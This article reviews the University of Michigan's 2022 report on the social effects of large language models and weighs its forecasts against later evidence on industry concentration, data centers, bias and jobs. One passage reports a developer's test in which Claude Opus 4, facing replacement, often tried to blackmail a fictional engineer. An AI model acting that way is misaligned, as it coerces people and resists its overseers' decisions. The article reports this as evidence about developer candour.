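# "What's in the Chatterbox?": the University of Michigan's 2022 report on large language models

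## What is the report, and how did its authors make their forecasts?

*What's in the Chatterbox?* (2022), by Johanna Okerlund, Evan Klasky and colleagues, is a 134-page report on the likely social effects of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a program that picks up patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate, summarize or translate language. The University of Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP) published the report on April 27, 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people outside the field had heard of LLMs then, and the authors noted that no country had a law specifically for them.

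The authors made six broad forecasts. They expected LLMs to worsen environmental injustice, increase companies' demand for data, quickly become accepted in existing institutions, reinforce inequality, reorganize work and expertise, and fragment society. They attributed the first three effects to how companies build LLMs and the other three to how people use them. The report also includes a case study on scientific research and ends with recommendations for governments, developers and scientists.

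### Authors and funding

STPP is part of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. Its Technology Assessment Project (TAP) studies the likely effects of new technologies, and had covered facial recognition in schools and vaccine hesitancy before LLMs.

The report has seven authors. Okerlund was a postdoctoral researcher in human-computer interaction with a background in computer science, and Klasky was finishing a master's degree in environmental justice. Aditya Middha and Sujin Kim were undergraduates, Middha in computer science and Kim in political science. Hannah Rosenfeld, a public policy graduate, had worked in the technology industry for more than seven years and was an author of TAP's facial recognition report. Molly Kleinman was STPP's managing director and held a doctorate in higher education policy. Shobita Parthasarathy, the last author, directed STPP and is a professor of public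 policy and women's studies who works on the politics of innovation. The report does not list who wrote which part, so readers cannot attribute any forecast to a particular author.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American grantmaker, paid for part of the study, and its grant record lists Parthasarathy as the investigator. In the university's announcement of the grant, *STPP wins grant to explore Large Language Models* (2021), Kleinman said the team would study past technologies because its earlier work had found that the newest inventions raise many of the same social and ethical questions as older ones. Past cases could therefore help with technologies that "people may say are too new to regulate." The foundation funded the study through a program on trust in algorithmic knowledge and wanted to learn how far people should trust what LLMs produce. This interest may be one reason science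 is the only field with its own chapter.

### How a large language model works

Early language programs such as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. From the 1980s, researchers increasingly let software find the patterns in text itself, and LLMs do this on an enormous scale. Okerlund and colleagues described three steps in building an LLM and took most of their figures from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 is now outdated, but it was the kind of model they had in mind.

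Developers begin by assembling a corpus, the collection of text on which they train the model. GPT-3's corpus was 570 gigabytes, or roughly 570,000 books of 400 pages each. No company could write that much text, so developers use existing text, mostly web pages and digitized books. They also give some sources more weight than others. For example, OpenAI's staff gave Wikipedia extra influence because they trusted it more than the rest of the web. Two of the book collections in GPT-3's corpus had no public description.

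To train the model, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents words as lists of numbers. Training on the corpus adjusts the model's parameters, the internal values that store patterns in how words and sentences fit together. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. The transformer, a design from 2017, made this scale practical because it lets a model relate any two words in a sentence, not only nearby ones. Training takes a lot of computing power, or compute. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-3's training could have cost $4.6 million. OpenAI's developers noticed errors in their data during training but did not start again because a second run would have cost too much.

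Fine-tuning, the last step, means training a finished model further on selected examples to change how it behaves. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 examples it had written of preferred answers on subjects such as violence and injustice, and the model's answers on those subjects changed drastically. The authors saw a weakness in this method because developers can correct only the problems they notice, and they decide for themselves what a good answer looks like.

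A user types some text, and the model predicts what should come next. The text can be a question, a headline or a half-finished program, so one model can do many jobs without separate training for each. When OpenAI showed people news articles and asked whether a human or GPT-3 had written them, they answered correctly 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also found in its tests that the model had absorbed violent associations with Islam and negative associations with Black people from its training text.

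The authors distinguished three roles that matter to all their predictions. An LLM developer such as OpenAI builds the model, an app developer builds a product on top of it, and an end user uses the product. For example, the app Viable used GPT-3 to summarize customer feedback, and its end users were the companies that wanted the summaries. Only a handful of firms could afford to be LLM developers in 2022, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Alibaba and Baidu. Much of the report's pessimism comes from the authors' doubt that so narrow a group would build a technology that served people unlike themselves.

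### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

The limited public debate about LLMs before 2022 owed a lot to a dispute at Google. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender and others. The paper dealt with the environmental impact of LLMs, the bias in their training data and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for corpora too large to inspect. Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked Gebru to withdraw it. Gebru said that managers ordered the retraction without telling her who had objected, and that Google fired her when she resisted. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave staff a different account in an email published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper had reached reviewers one day before its deadline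 instead of two weeks, and that it ignored newer research on efficiency and on reducing bias. He added that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, such as identifying everyone consulted in the review, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Google later acknowledged fault in the split, and Dean apologized for how he had handled it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

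Google also fired Mitchell, and the paper came out without the company's edits. Okerlund and colleagues gave Gebru's version of events, attributed to her, and left out Dean's. The omission matters somewhat because they later used the episode as evidence of how developers treat criticism.

### The analogical case study method

In early 2022 there was little direct evidence about the social effects of LLMs. The literature was small, and nearly all of it came from computer scientists who worked on language and from journalists. The Michigan team therefore used what it calls an analogical case study, which forecasts a new technology's effects from the history of similar older technologies.

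The team began work in May 2021 with training in the history and sociology of technology. Members read some speculative fiction about AI to stimulate their imaginations, then reviewed what others had predicted for LLMs. Next they brainstormed two kinds of cases to compare with LLMs. Type 1 cases resemble LLMs in function because they process large amounts of data, often to predict something. Type 2 cases have effects that LLMs are expected to have, such as racial bias or heavy energy use.

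The team drew its six forecasts from dozens of varied cases. To study bias, it looked at the spirometer, a device for measuring lung function whose software assumes lower normal values for Black patients. To study what happens to professional expertise, it looked at traffic lights, which replaced police officers in directing traffic. It also looked at biobanks, large stores of DNA and other data that researchers use to study and predict disease. Members presented their cases to one another, considered what each implied for LLMs, and drew up a further list of cases. They repeated this process until they were confident that they had found all the implications they could anticipate.

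The university's press release, *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study* (2022), credited STPP with pioneering the method, but the idea is older. In *Real-time technology assessment* (2002), which Okerlund and colleagues cite, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed analogical case studies as one part of a larger research program. The other parts were the mapping of current research, communication and early warning, and technology assessment and choice. STPP turned the case studies into a freestanding method.

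### A worked forecast: winning acceptance and deflecting blame

The forecast that LLMs would quickly become normal is an example of this method. The authors expected developers to present LLMs as empowering and adaptable, tie them to institutions people already trust, and deflect blame when things went wrong.

For the promise of empowerment, "What's in the Chatterbox?" uses the example of One Laptop per Child, which Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab founded in 2005 to supply children around the world with rugged computers at about $200 each. Negroponte told investors and governments that children would use the computers to teach themselves and their parents, and so escape poverty. The report compares this promise to early claims that LLMs would bring legal aid to people without lawyers. For adaptability, it uses the example of early cars. Many American farmers hated them until some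 used the engines to shell corn and shear sheep, and manufacturers then changed their designs and advertising to suit these uses.

"What's in the Chatterbox?" bases its forecast about trusted institutions on the history of facial recognition. Police used the technology at the 2001 Super Bowl, and security companies later sold it to schools, universities and airlines. Support from the police and academia made it harder to challenge, even as evidence grew that it was inaccurate for marginalized communities, the authors' term for groups with little power or poor representation.

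The report's main example of shifting blame is the Boeing 737 MAX. According to the authors, Boeing installed a new flight-control system without alerting regulators, and when one of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the company pointed to human error and argued that the pilots should have known what to do. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. Governments then grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the design. One Laptop per Child is a milder example. Many of its laptops broke or sat unused, and when its developers admitted failure at all, they said that the necessary support had been missing. Based on such cases, the authors predicted that LLM developers would first ignore a fault, then blame users or infrastructure, and would escape real scrutiny unless there was a catastrophe or the people affected found one another and organized.

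Later events support some of these forecasts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Other families sued that year with similar allegations, and a large group of state attorneys general warned AI companies in a joint letter that they would hold the companies accountable for harm to children. OpenAI's reply to the Raines was close to what the authors expected. In its answer to the court in November 2025, the company attributed the harm to the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT, much as Boeing had blamed the pilots of its planes.

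Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fits the forecast less well. In 2025 it published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and received emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so it could have blamed the result on the artificial setting. Instead, it published the result and added that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than earlier models had. Anthropic was testing its own model, and a staged test is not the same as a customer complaint. Even so, its public criticism of the model is a counterexample to the claim that developers always deflect criticism.

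The authors had partly allowed for this. They knew that scientists in geoengineering and human gene editing had begun to take voluntary steps to build public trust, and they thought LLM developers had not done the same because LLMs drew little attention, while those fields were highly controversial. By that reasoning, developers should become more candid as scrutiny rises, and scrutiny of LLMs has risen enormously since April 2022.

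### Does the reasoning hold?

Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies develop and respond to technologies in recurring patterns.
2. LLMs resemble the chosen older technologies in the features that produced those patterns.
3. The chosen cases are a fair sample, so technologies that turned out differently have not dropped out of sight.
4. LLMs will therefore probably have similar effects.

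The belief in recurring patterns comes from science and technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. The blame cases give it some support, since carmakers, Boeing and a charitable laptop program have little in common, yet all blamed someone or something else. But a pattern is only reliable if the history behind it is accurate, and popular history is often oversimplified. RWTH Aachen, a German university, published such a warning about using the history of nuclear weapons as a guide to regulating AI. It is too simple to say, as the familiar account does, that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

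It is harder to judge how closely the historical cases resemble LLMs. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, whose advice on historical analogies The Strategist summarized in *Another Munich crisis?*, held that a wide range of analogies usually serves better than one hackneyed comparison. The Michigan team did well by that standard. But Neustadt and May also held that anyone who uses an analogy is committed to definite claims about what caused what, and the report is weaker on this point. One Laptop per Child was a humanitarian project with disappointing demand. The authors applied its sales pitch to LLMs but not its failure, because they expected LLMs to spread widely. That was a sensible choice, but their method didn't require it. Boeing worked under aviation regulators who could ground its planes, while LLM developers in 2022 had no such regulator. The laptop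 program, Boeing and OpenAI share a reputation to protect and something to promote, but so does almost any organization with a product, so the forecast about blame would be nearly as plausible without the historical cases.

The team picked Type 2 cases because they showed the harms that people already expected from LLMs, which makes it circular to use them as evidence that LLMs will cause those harms. If researchers look for technologies with racial bias, finding it in every one doesn't make bias in LLMs any more likely. The cases can still show what tends to happen once a harm exists. For example, an anthropologist pointed out in 2020 that the pulse oximeter, a device that measures oxygen in the blood, was probably less accurate on darker skin. Physicians confirmed this within months and newspapers covered it, but hospitals went on using the device. That history is a reason to think that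 proof of bias, by itself, will not get a biased LLM withdrawn.

The team did not simply confirm its members' initial beliefs. Parthasarathy told *Nature*, in an interview that *Scientific American* reprinted as *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science* (2022), that she had "originally thought" LLMs could have democratizing and empowering effects. Some of the cases also point to benefits. Because cochlear implants can spare deaf people from sharing private matters with an interpreter, the authors expected LLMs to give some users a greater sense of privacy.

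Still, the report gives no rule for weighing cases that point the other way, and it doesn't list any comparisons that the team considered and dropped. The team stopped when its members ran out of new implications, which tests how thoroughly they had searched their own ideas but not whether those ideas were right. *AI is Like…*, from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and reviews cases where the choice of analogy materially influenced policy. A team that started from the pocket calculator or the spreadsheet could have followed the same steps in good faith and reached more optimistic conclusions.

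The forecasts also lack probabilities and mostly lack dates, which makes them hard to score. They alternate between "will," "are likely to" and "we expect" with no evident difference in confidence. Parthasarathy (2024), in *Using historical cases to shape public and policy discussion about emerging technologies*, reported that the approach had accurately predicted many of the impacts of the technologies it covered, but that the lack of quantitative data had puzzled some readers. Their puzzlement is reasonable, because without a standard set in advance, authors and critics can each judge the results in their own favor.

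The best reply is that the forecasts were never meant to be exact. In the passage that Okerlund and colleagues quote, Guston and Sarewitz claim only that knowing who responded to past innovations, and how, can help people understand how society may respond to new ones. When the report came out, Okerlund added the practical reason that a technology can spread widely and its harms can then take years to correct. A government that waits for good data on an LLM's effects may get it too late to act easily. On this view, a forecast succeeds if it alerts officials to a plausible harm early enough.

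This reply works for precautions that cost little. The report recommended a public system for complaints about LLMs, which is worth having even if most of the predicted harms never happen. But it also recommended a guaranteed basic income as part of the response to lost jobs, and to fund that, a legislature would need some idea of how many jobs would be lost and how soon.

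## Who did it expect to gain from large language models, and who to bear the costs?

Okerlund and colleagues expected LLMs to benefit mainly the companies that build them and people whose language and culture already dominate the training data. They expected the costs to fall on communities near data centers and mines, on people whose writing and personal details go into the models, and on the patients, welfare applicants and speakers of other languages whom the models would serve badly.

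### Control by a few companies

"What's in the Chatterbox?" bases its forecast of concentrated power on the market in 2022, not on a historical case. At the time, the cost of computing kept almost everyone except large technology companies from building an LLM. University researchers needed corporate partners to work on the largest models, and Google, IBM and Wells Fargo helped fund a prominent AI center at Stanford. Even the open alternatives had corporate support. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, built GPT-J as a free counterpart to GPT-3 using computing power donated by CoreWeave, a cloud company in the chipmaker Nvidia's partner network. GPT-J, with about 6 billion parameters, was far smaller than GPT-3 and performed less well. The report concluded that such projects would probably reinforce the big developers' priorities, and that outsiders would struggle to test the leading models.

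Access to LLMs is now much wider than this account suggests. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and fine-tune the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on an index of benchmark results. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The real gap may be larger, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

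Using a model of a given quality has also become far cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell fastest soon after a model first reached a given score, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

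Roodman and Bye acknowledged that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what real work costs. Investors may also be paying for part of the price cut. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A net loss covers much more than the cost of answering users, so it can't show how large any subsidy is.

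Building a leading model, by contrast, has become far more expensive since GPT-3, whose training cost an estimated $4.6 million. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. His figure covers the whole compute and infrastructure bill, so it isn't directly comparable with the cost of one training run, but spending has clearly risen. Rubio-Licht reported that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front.

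"What's in the Chatterbox?" was right about who could afford to build leading models, although the companies have changed. Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot was on its 2022 list of major developers. The newsletter Interconnects AI counted four substantive providers of closed models and many more of open ones, though users of open models concentrate on a few.

The authors' doubts about open projects also remain partly justified. Amazon is one of the world's largest technology companies, and people who use its open weights depend on it to keep publishing them. Open weights do help outsiders test a model, one of the authors' main concerns. But a developer can publish the weights and keep the training corpus secret, whereas EleutherAI had released both.

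### Communities near data centers

"What's in the Chatterbox?" predicted that LLMs would require many more data centers, which already used about 2% of US electricity in 2022. It also predicted that poor and minority communities would bear the burden of these buildings through lost homes, scarcer water, higher electricity bills and dirtier air. The companies' infrastructure spending supports the first prediction, but it is harder to establish who bears the burden.

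"What's in the Chatterbox?" used existing data centers as evidence about electricity use and pollution. Quincy, a rural town in Washington State, attracted Microsoft with tax breaks, cheap electricity and the promise of a new substation. Microsoft and Yahoo together came to use 41.8 million watts there, more than four times the 9.5 million that all the homes and small businesses used. Residents feared power shortages, higher prices and cancer from the exhaust of Microsoft's 24 backup diesel generators. In Santa Clara, California, another Microsoft data center was one of the largest stationary diesel polluters in the Bay Area.

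A one-gigawatt data center running at full power would use about 24 times as much electricity as Microsoft and Yahoo did in Quincy. That makes the forecast of higher bills more plausible, but large demand doesn't automatically raise household bills. It does so if a utility spreads the cost of new power lines and substations over all its customers. A contract that makes the data center pay that cost can prevent this, so the outcome depends largely on utilities and their regulators. The harm from diesel generators depends on how often they run and how close people live to them.

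"What's in the Chatterbox?" says that a medium-sized, high-density data center needs 360,000 gallons of water a day, and that Ann Arbor, Michigan, a city of nearly 130,000 people, uses 5 billion gallons a year. These figures are easy to misread because one is daily and the other annual. Over a year, the data center would use about 131 million gallons, or 2.6% of the city's total, which is the share of roughly 3,400 residents. A city could probably supply one such data center, but a small town in a drought might not be able to. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google won approval for several data centers during a severe drought and, citing trade secrets, refused to disclose how much water they would use. The report also notes that a fifth of US data centers rely on watersheds under moderate to high stress. For the people who depend on those watersheds, that stress matters more than the average amount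 a data center uses.

The forecast of displacement is much weaker. "What's in the Chatterbox?" compared data centers to the federal highway program, which city planners used to clear neighborhoods they considered blighted, most of them Black or immigrant. The program displaced about 32,400 families a year in the early 1960s. (The report's summary describes all of these families as Black or immigrant, but the chapter does not.) Planners wanted those neighborhoods gone, and a highway into a city has to cross land where people live. A data center can go on an empty site, and the report noted that cheap rural land was becoming more attractive to developers. It put a typical data center at 100,000 square feet, a little over two acres, and the largest in the United States at over 3 million square feet, about 70 acres. The report gave no example of a data center that had forced people from their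 homes.

"What's in the Chatterbox?" makes a better comparison with fracking in the northwestern United States, where an influx of workers and money raised housing prices and pushed out longtime residents, especially those on fixed incomes. A data center could have a similar effect during construction. But rising rents would then be what displaced people, rather than the clearance of whole neighborhoods, and a town could respond with housing policy.

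"What's in the Chatterbox?" also describes harm at the mines that supply metals for servers. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces about 70% of the world's cobalt, and some of its miners work informally for very low pay, without proper safety equipment. More servers will increase demand for such metals. But the report doesn't estimate how much of the cobalt goes into data centers, so readers can't tell how much of the harm to attribute to LLMs.

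Finally, "What's in the Chatterbox?" expected the US government to designate data centers as critical infrastructure, a status that gives essential facilities special legal protection. Australia had done this for data storage and processing in 2021. The report warned that officials might then use the designation against protesters, as some had done with oil and gas facilities. More than a dozen US states had passed laws with tougher penalties for protests at pipelines. In Louisiana in 2018, officers working for a pipeline company arrested three people who were observing construction from a canoe and a kayak. The company accused them of unlawfully entering critical infrastructure, a felony under state law, but prosecutors later dropped the charges.

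This argument combines federal and state law. Under the federal system, companies share information with the government in return for protection. The criminal penalties in the pipeline cases came from state laws. A federal designation would not by itself make it a crime to protest at a data center, so the report's summary goes too far when it predicts that the authorities will treat attempted protests as crimes. State legislators could, however, extend their pipeline laws to data centers without a federal designation.

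### People whose text and data companies collect

LLM developers also need text, much of it written by people who don't know that a company is using it. Some of them technically agreed by accepting the terms of a site such as Reddit, though few people read such terms. Okerlund and colleagues thought the problem would remain even if everyone read them. A person who posts about a relative's illness reveals something about someone who never agreed to anything. A model might also combine scattered details, each harmless alone, into a profile of a person's health, politics or immigration status.

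Geneticists had faced this problem for decades. A person who tests positive for the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, also learns something about their children's risk. Police identified the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California, through the genetic profiles of distant relatives. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave DNA to university researchers for work on diabetes, and other scientists then used it to study the tribe's origins and possible genetic links to mental illness. The tribe sued and won a settlement, but it no longer trusted the university.

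These cases show why one person's consent may not be enough, but it is less clear that the solutions would work for LLMs. Geneticists have tried asking a community's representatives for permission as well as each participant, and some have set up community boards to review their papers. That is possible when researchers approach a tribe with recognized leaders. But a company that crawls the web collects text from millions of strangers, and nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone who has posted about a relative. The other suggestion, letting people choose which uses of their data to allow, would be easier to apply to new posts than to text already in a corpus.

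"What's in the Chatterbox?" distinguished this kind of inference from the simpler danger that a model memorizes private text. An attacker can type the beginning of a sentence, such as one introducing somebody's phone number, and see whether the model completes it correctly. Removing names and numbers from the corpus reduces that risk but does little to stop a model from drawing conclusions about people from the remaining text.

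"What's in the Chatterbox?" also predicted that people would respond by sharing less online, which would hurt hospitals and banks that need accurate information. Its main evidence was the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company, which exposed the data of more than 140 million people. In a later survey, 54.2% of respondents said Equifax should no longer serve as a credit bureau. The survey is weak evidence for the prediction because it measured opinions of one company, and people often keep using services they distrust.

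"What's in the Chatterbox?" predicted that attempts to make LLMs fairer could themselves cause harm. If a model works badly for a group because the corpus contains little of its writing, developers have a reason to seek out more. When Google faced the same problem with facial recognition, a contractor it hired targeted homeless Black people in Atlanta for face scans, rushing them through consent forms and misleading them about the purpose. But scarce data can also give a community bargaining power. Te Hiku Media, an Indigenous-owned nonprofit in New Zealand, refused to hand over hundreds of hours of Māori recordings and used them to build its own speech recognition technology. Whether a group can protect itself this way depends largely on whether it has an organization that can refuse.

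"What's in the Chatterbox?" expressed less concern about copyright. It said that developers crawled the web carefully enough to stay within the law, and it cited US court decisions that allowed computers to index, search and archive copyrighted books. European Union law also permitted the text and data mining needed to build a corpus. The report was too confident, even given what was known in 2022. A search index helps readers find a book, but an LLM can produce text that competes with it, so a court that accepts the index need not accept the LLM. How a company obtained its copies may also matter, and the report could not have checked this for GPT-3 because OpenAI had not fully described that model's corpus.

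### Patients, welfare applicants and speakers of other languages

"What's in the Chatterbox?" used the spirometer, which has lower normal values for Black patients, as its main example of how biased text can lead to biased decisions about who gets help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal value is 4.0 liters for a white patient and 3.4 liters for a Black patient of the same age and height. If both breathe out 3.0 liters, the white patient is at 75% of normal and the Black patient at 88%. A doctor who investigates anything below 80% will then investigate only the white patient, although their lungs performed identically. In 1999 an insulation manufacturer used the same reasoning against its own employees, so that Black workers with asbestos-related disease had to show worse lung function than white colleagues to qualify for compensation.

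An LLM could pass on this error without anyone programming it to. If the medical papers in its corpus treat the lower value as fact, the model may tell a Black patient that a worrying result is normal. If the papers ignore a group altogether, the model may give its members advice suited to other people. "What's in the Chatterbox?" expected such mistakes to be hard to notice because people would assume that software trained on so much data was objective.

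The analogy is imperfect. Engineers can find the race adjustment in a spirometer's software and delete it, but the equivalent assumption in an LLM is spread across its parameters and may appear only with certain questions. An LLM's training data may, however, also include research criticizing the adjustment, so the model might warn a patient about it, which a spirometer can't do. A fair test would give a model the same medical case many times, changing only the patient's race, and compare the advice.

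In its other medical example, the pulse oximeter, the report wrongly states that physicians confirmed the device's racial bias in a randomized controlled trial. Sjoding and colleagues did a retrospective study of 10,000 patients, according to *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*. They compared oximeter readings with blood tests, and could not have randomly assigned patients to a race. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching guide for medical instructors, gives the main result. Among patients whose oximeter showed a reassuring oxygen level of 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

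The mistake doesn't affect the finding of bias. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found the same pattern. The consequences are less certain. The Michigan report said that the faulty readings had probably led hospitals to turn away Black patients early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about differences in clinical harm, although it suggested that Black patients with undetected low oxygen may receive poorer treatment.

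Outside medicine, "What's in the Chatterbox?" cited a program that scored the risk that a child was being harmed, which child welfare officials used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A family's score rose when it asked for public help such as childcare or therapy. Richer families paid for the same help privately, so their scores stayed low. A high score made a home visit more likely, and a visit could lead to events that the program later counted as proof that the score had been right. Staff were supposed to make their own judgments, but over time their scores drifted toward the program's. The report predicted similar results if agencies used LLMs to screen applicants. This example supports that prediction better than the medical devices do, because the program ranks people using historical records.

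"What's in the Chatterbox?" also expected LLMs to favor speakers of English and Chinese, the languages that dominated the corpora. Its summary expressed doubt that LLMs would meet the goals set for them in translation, even to and from those two languages. That claim was broader than the report's reasoning supported, which was that translation quality depends on how much of a language is in the corpus. By that logic, Spanish or French, with huge amounts of text online, should do far better than a language with few written records, and the forecast should have treated them separately. The danger is greatest for languages such as the 175 Indigenous ones still spoken in the United States, down from 300. Their speakers may have to choose between giving companies more recordings and texts, with the risks that Te Hiku wanted to avoid, and relying on models that serve them poorly.

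Poor translation could do further damage if institutions trust it too much. Some deaf activists feared that hearing people would see cochlear implants as a cure and stop paying for interpreters, although the implants give only partial hearing and don't work for everyone. The report warned that hospitals and courts might likewise replace interpreters with LLMs to save money. It argued that a human interpreter can notice confusion and ask a clarifying question, and that an LLM can't. That is hard to reconcile with its expectation that LLMs would hold coherent conversations. But even if LLMs can ask such questions, the concern remains, because a hospital administrator who speaks only English can't tell a good translation into a patient's language from a bad one, and the patient may not know that anything has gone wrong.

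## What did it expect to happen to work and to science?

Okerlund and colleagues expected LLMs to change other occupations besides interpreting. They thought most jobs would survive, but LLMs would take over routine tasks and leave people with the harder and riskier ones. In science, they expected LLMs to help with reading and writing, but also to strengthen publishers and make peer review more conservative.

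### How jobs would change

Genetic counseling was the report's main example of a skilled job. For most of the 20th century, families worried about an inherited disease consulted specialists, who studied the family's history and helped with decisions about marriage and children. Companies then began selling genetic tests directly to the public for much less. The specialist clinics survived but now deal mostly with complex cases. Similarly, when supermarkets installed self-checkout machines, they retrained cashiers to help customers use them. Those cashiers have fewer friendly chats and meet more people who are already annoyed.

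Both cases show that an occupation can outlive the automation of its main task, but the report doesn't say how many people kept their jobs. If a store replaces eight of its ten cashiers with machines and has the other two supervise, it transforms the job but cuts most of the positions. In the genetic testing case, the report's summary says that counselors took on the difficult work, but the chapter adds that much of the risk fell on patients and family doctors, who had to interpret test results without training. The chapter's account may better predict the effects of LLMs, since someone who asks a chatbot about a contract may have no lawyer to check the answer.

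The report expected some jobs to disappear, as happened when the telegraph let buyers and sellers deal with each other directly and removed the need for many wholesalers. The telegraph also spread false rumors that caused financial panics, so companies began selling reliable commercial information. The summary predicts that LLMs will completely eliminate content moderation, the work of checking what people post on social media, but the chapter never argues for this. Instead, it treats moderation as a model for the jobs LLMs would create, with well-paid policy staff in cities such as San Francisco and poorly paid workers in the Philippines or India who look at disturbing posts all day.

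Such work already existed when the report came out. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Billy Perrigo of Time (2023) reported that in November 2021 OpenAI began sending violent and sexually abusive text to a contractor in Kenya, whose workers labeled it so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

### Employment since ChatGPT

So far, American payroll data support the forecast that most jobs would survive. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed millions of workers through records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose about 4%.

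Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. The first group is about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the second. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. The Michigan team described automation in a similar way, but missed that employers have less reason to hire beginners if LLMs leave only the hard tasks that beginners can't do yet. The report's chapter on work doesn't distinguish beginners from experienced staff, and only describes how jobs change for people who already have them.

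It isn't certain that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes another possible cause, a general hiring slowdown, which reduces the number of young employees even if firms aren't targeting junior jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but fell outside the usual definition of unemployment. That finding is compatible with the gap, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different one. Brookings, an American think tank, warned that lasting effects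 could also take years to appear in the data.

Some evidence supports the forecast of new occupations. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found one that didn't exist before AI. But a survey like this can't count the jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

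Call centers are a harder test of the report's claim that LLMs would change customer service jobs. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to grow along with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

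Few of the workers who leave move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The report may still be right about the workers who stay, whose calls could well be getting harder, but Revelio's figures don't measure that.

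By contrast, Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reported growth in the Philippines, one of the world's main outsourcing centers. An industry association counted 1.68 million full-time workers in contact centers and related services, up 4%. The count includes other kinds of back-office work, so it could rise even if fewer people answered phones. Work may also be moving there from richer countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when AI lowers language barriers. If so, LLMs could move jobs from American agents to Filipino ones, at least until the software can handle the calls alone.

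### Resistance from workers

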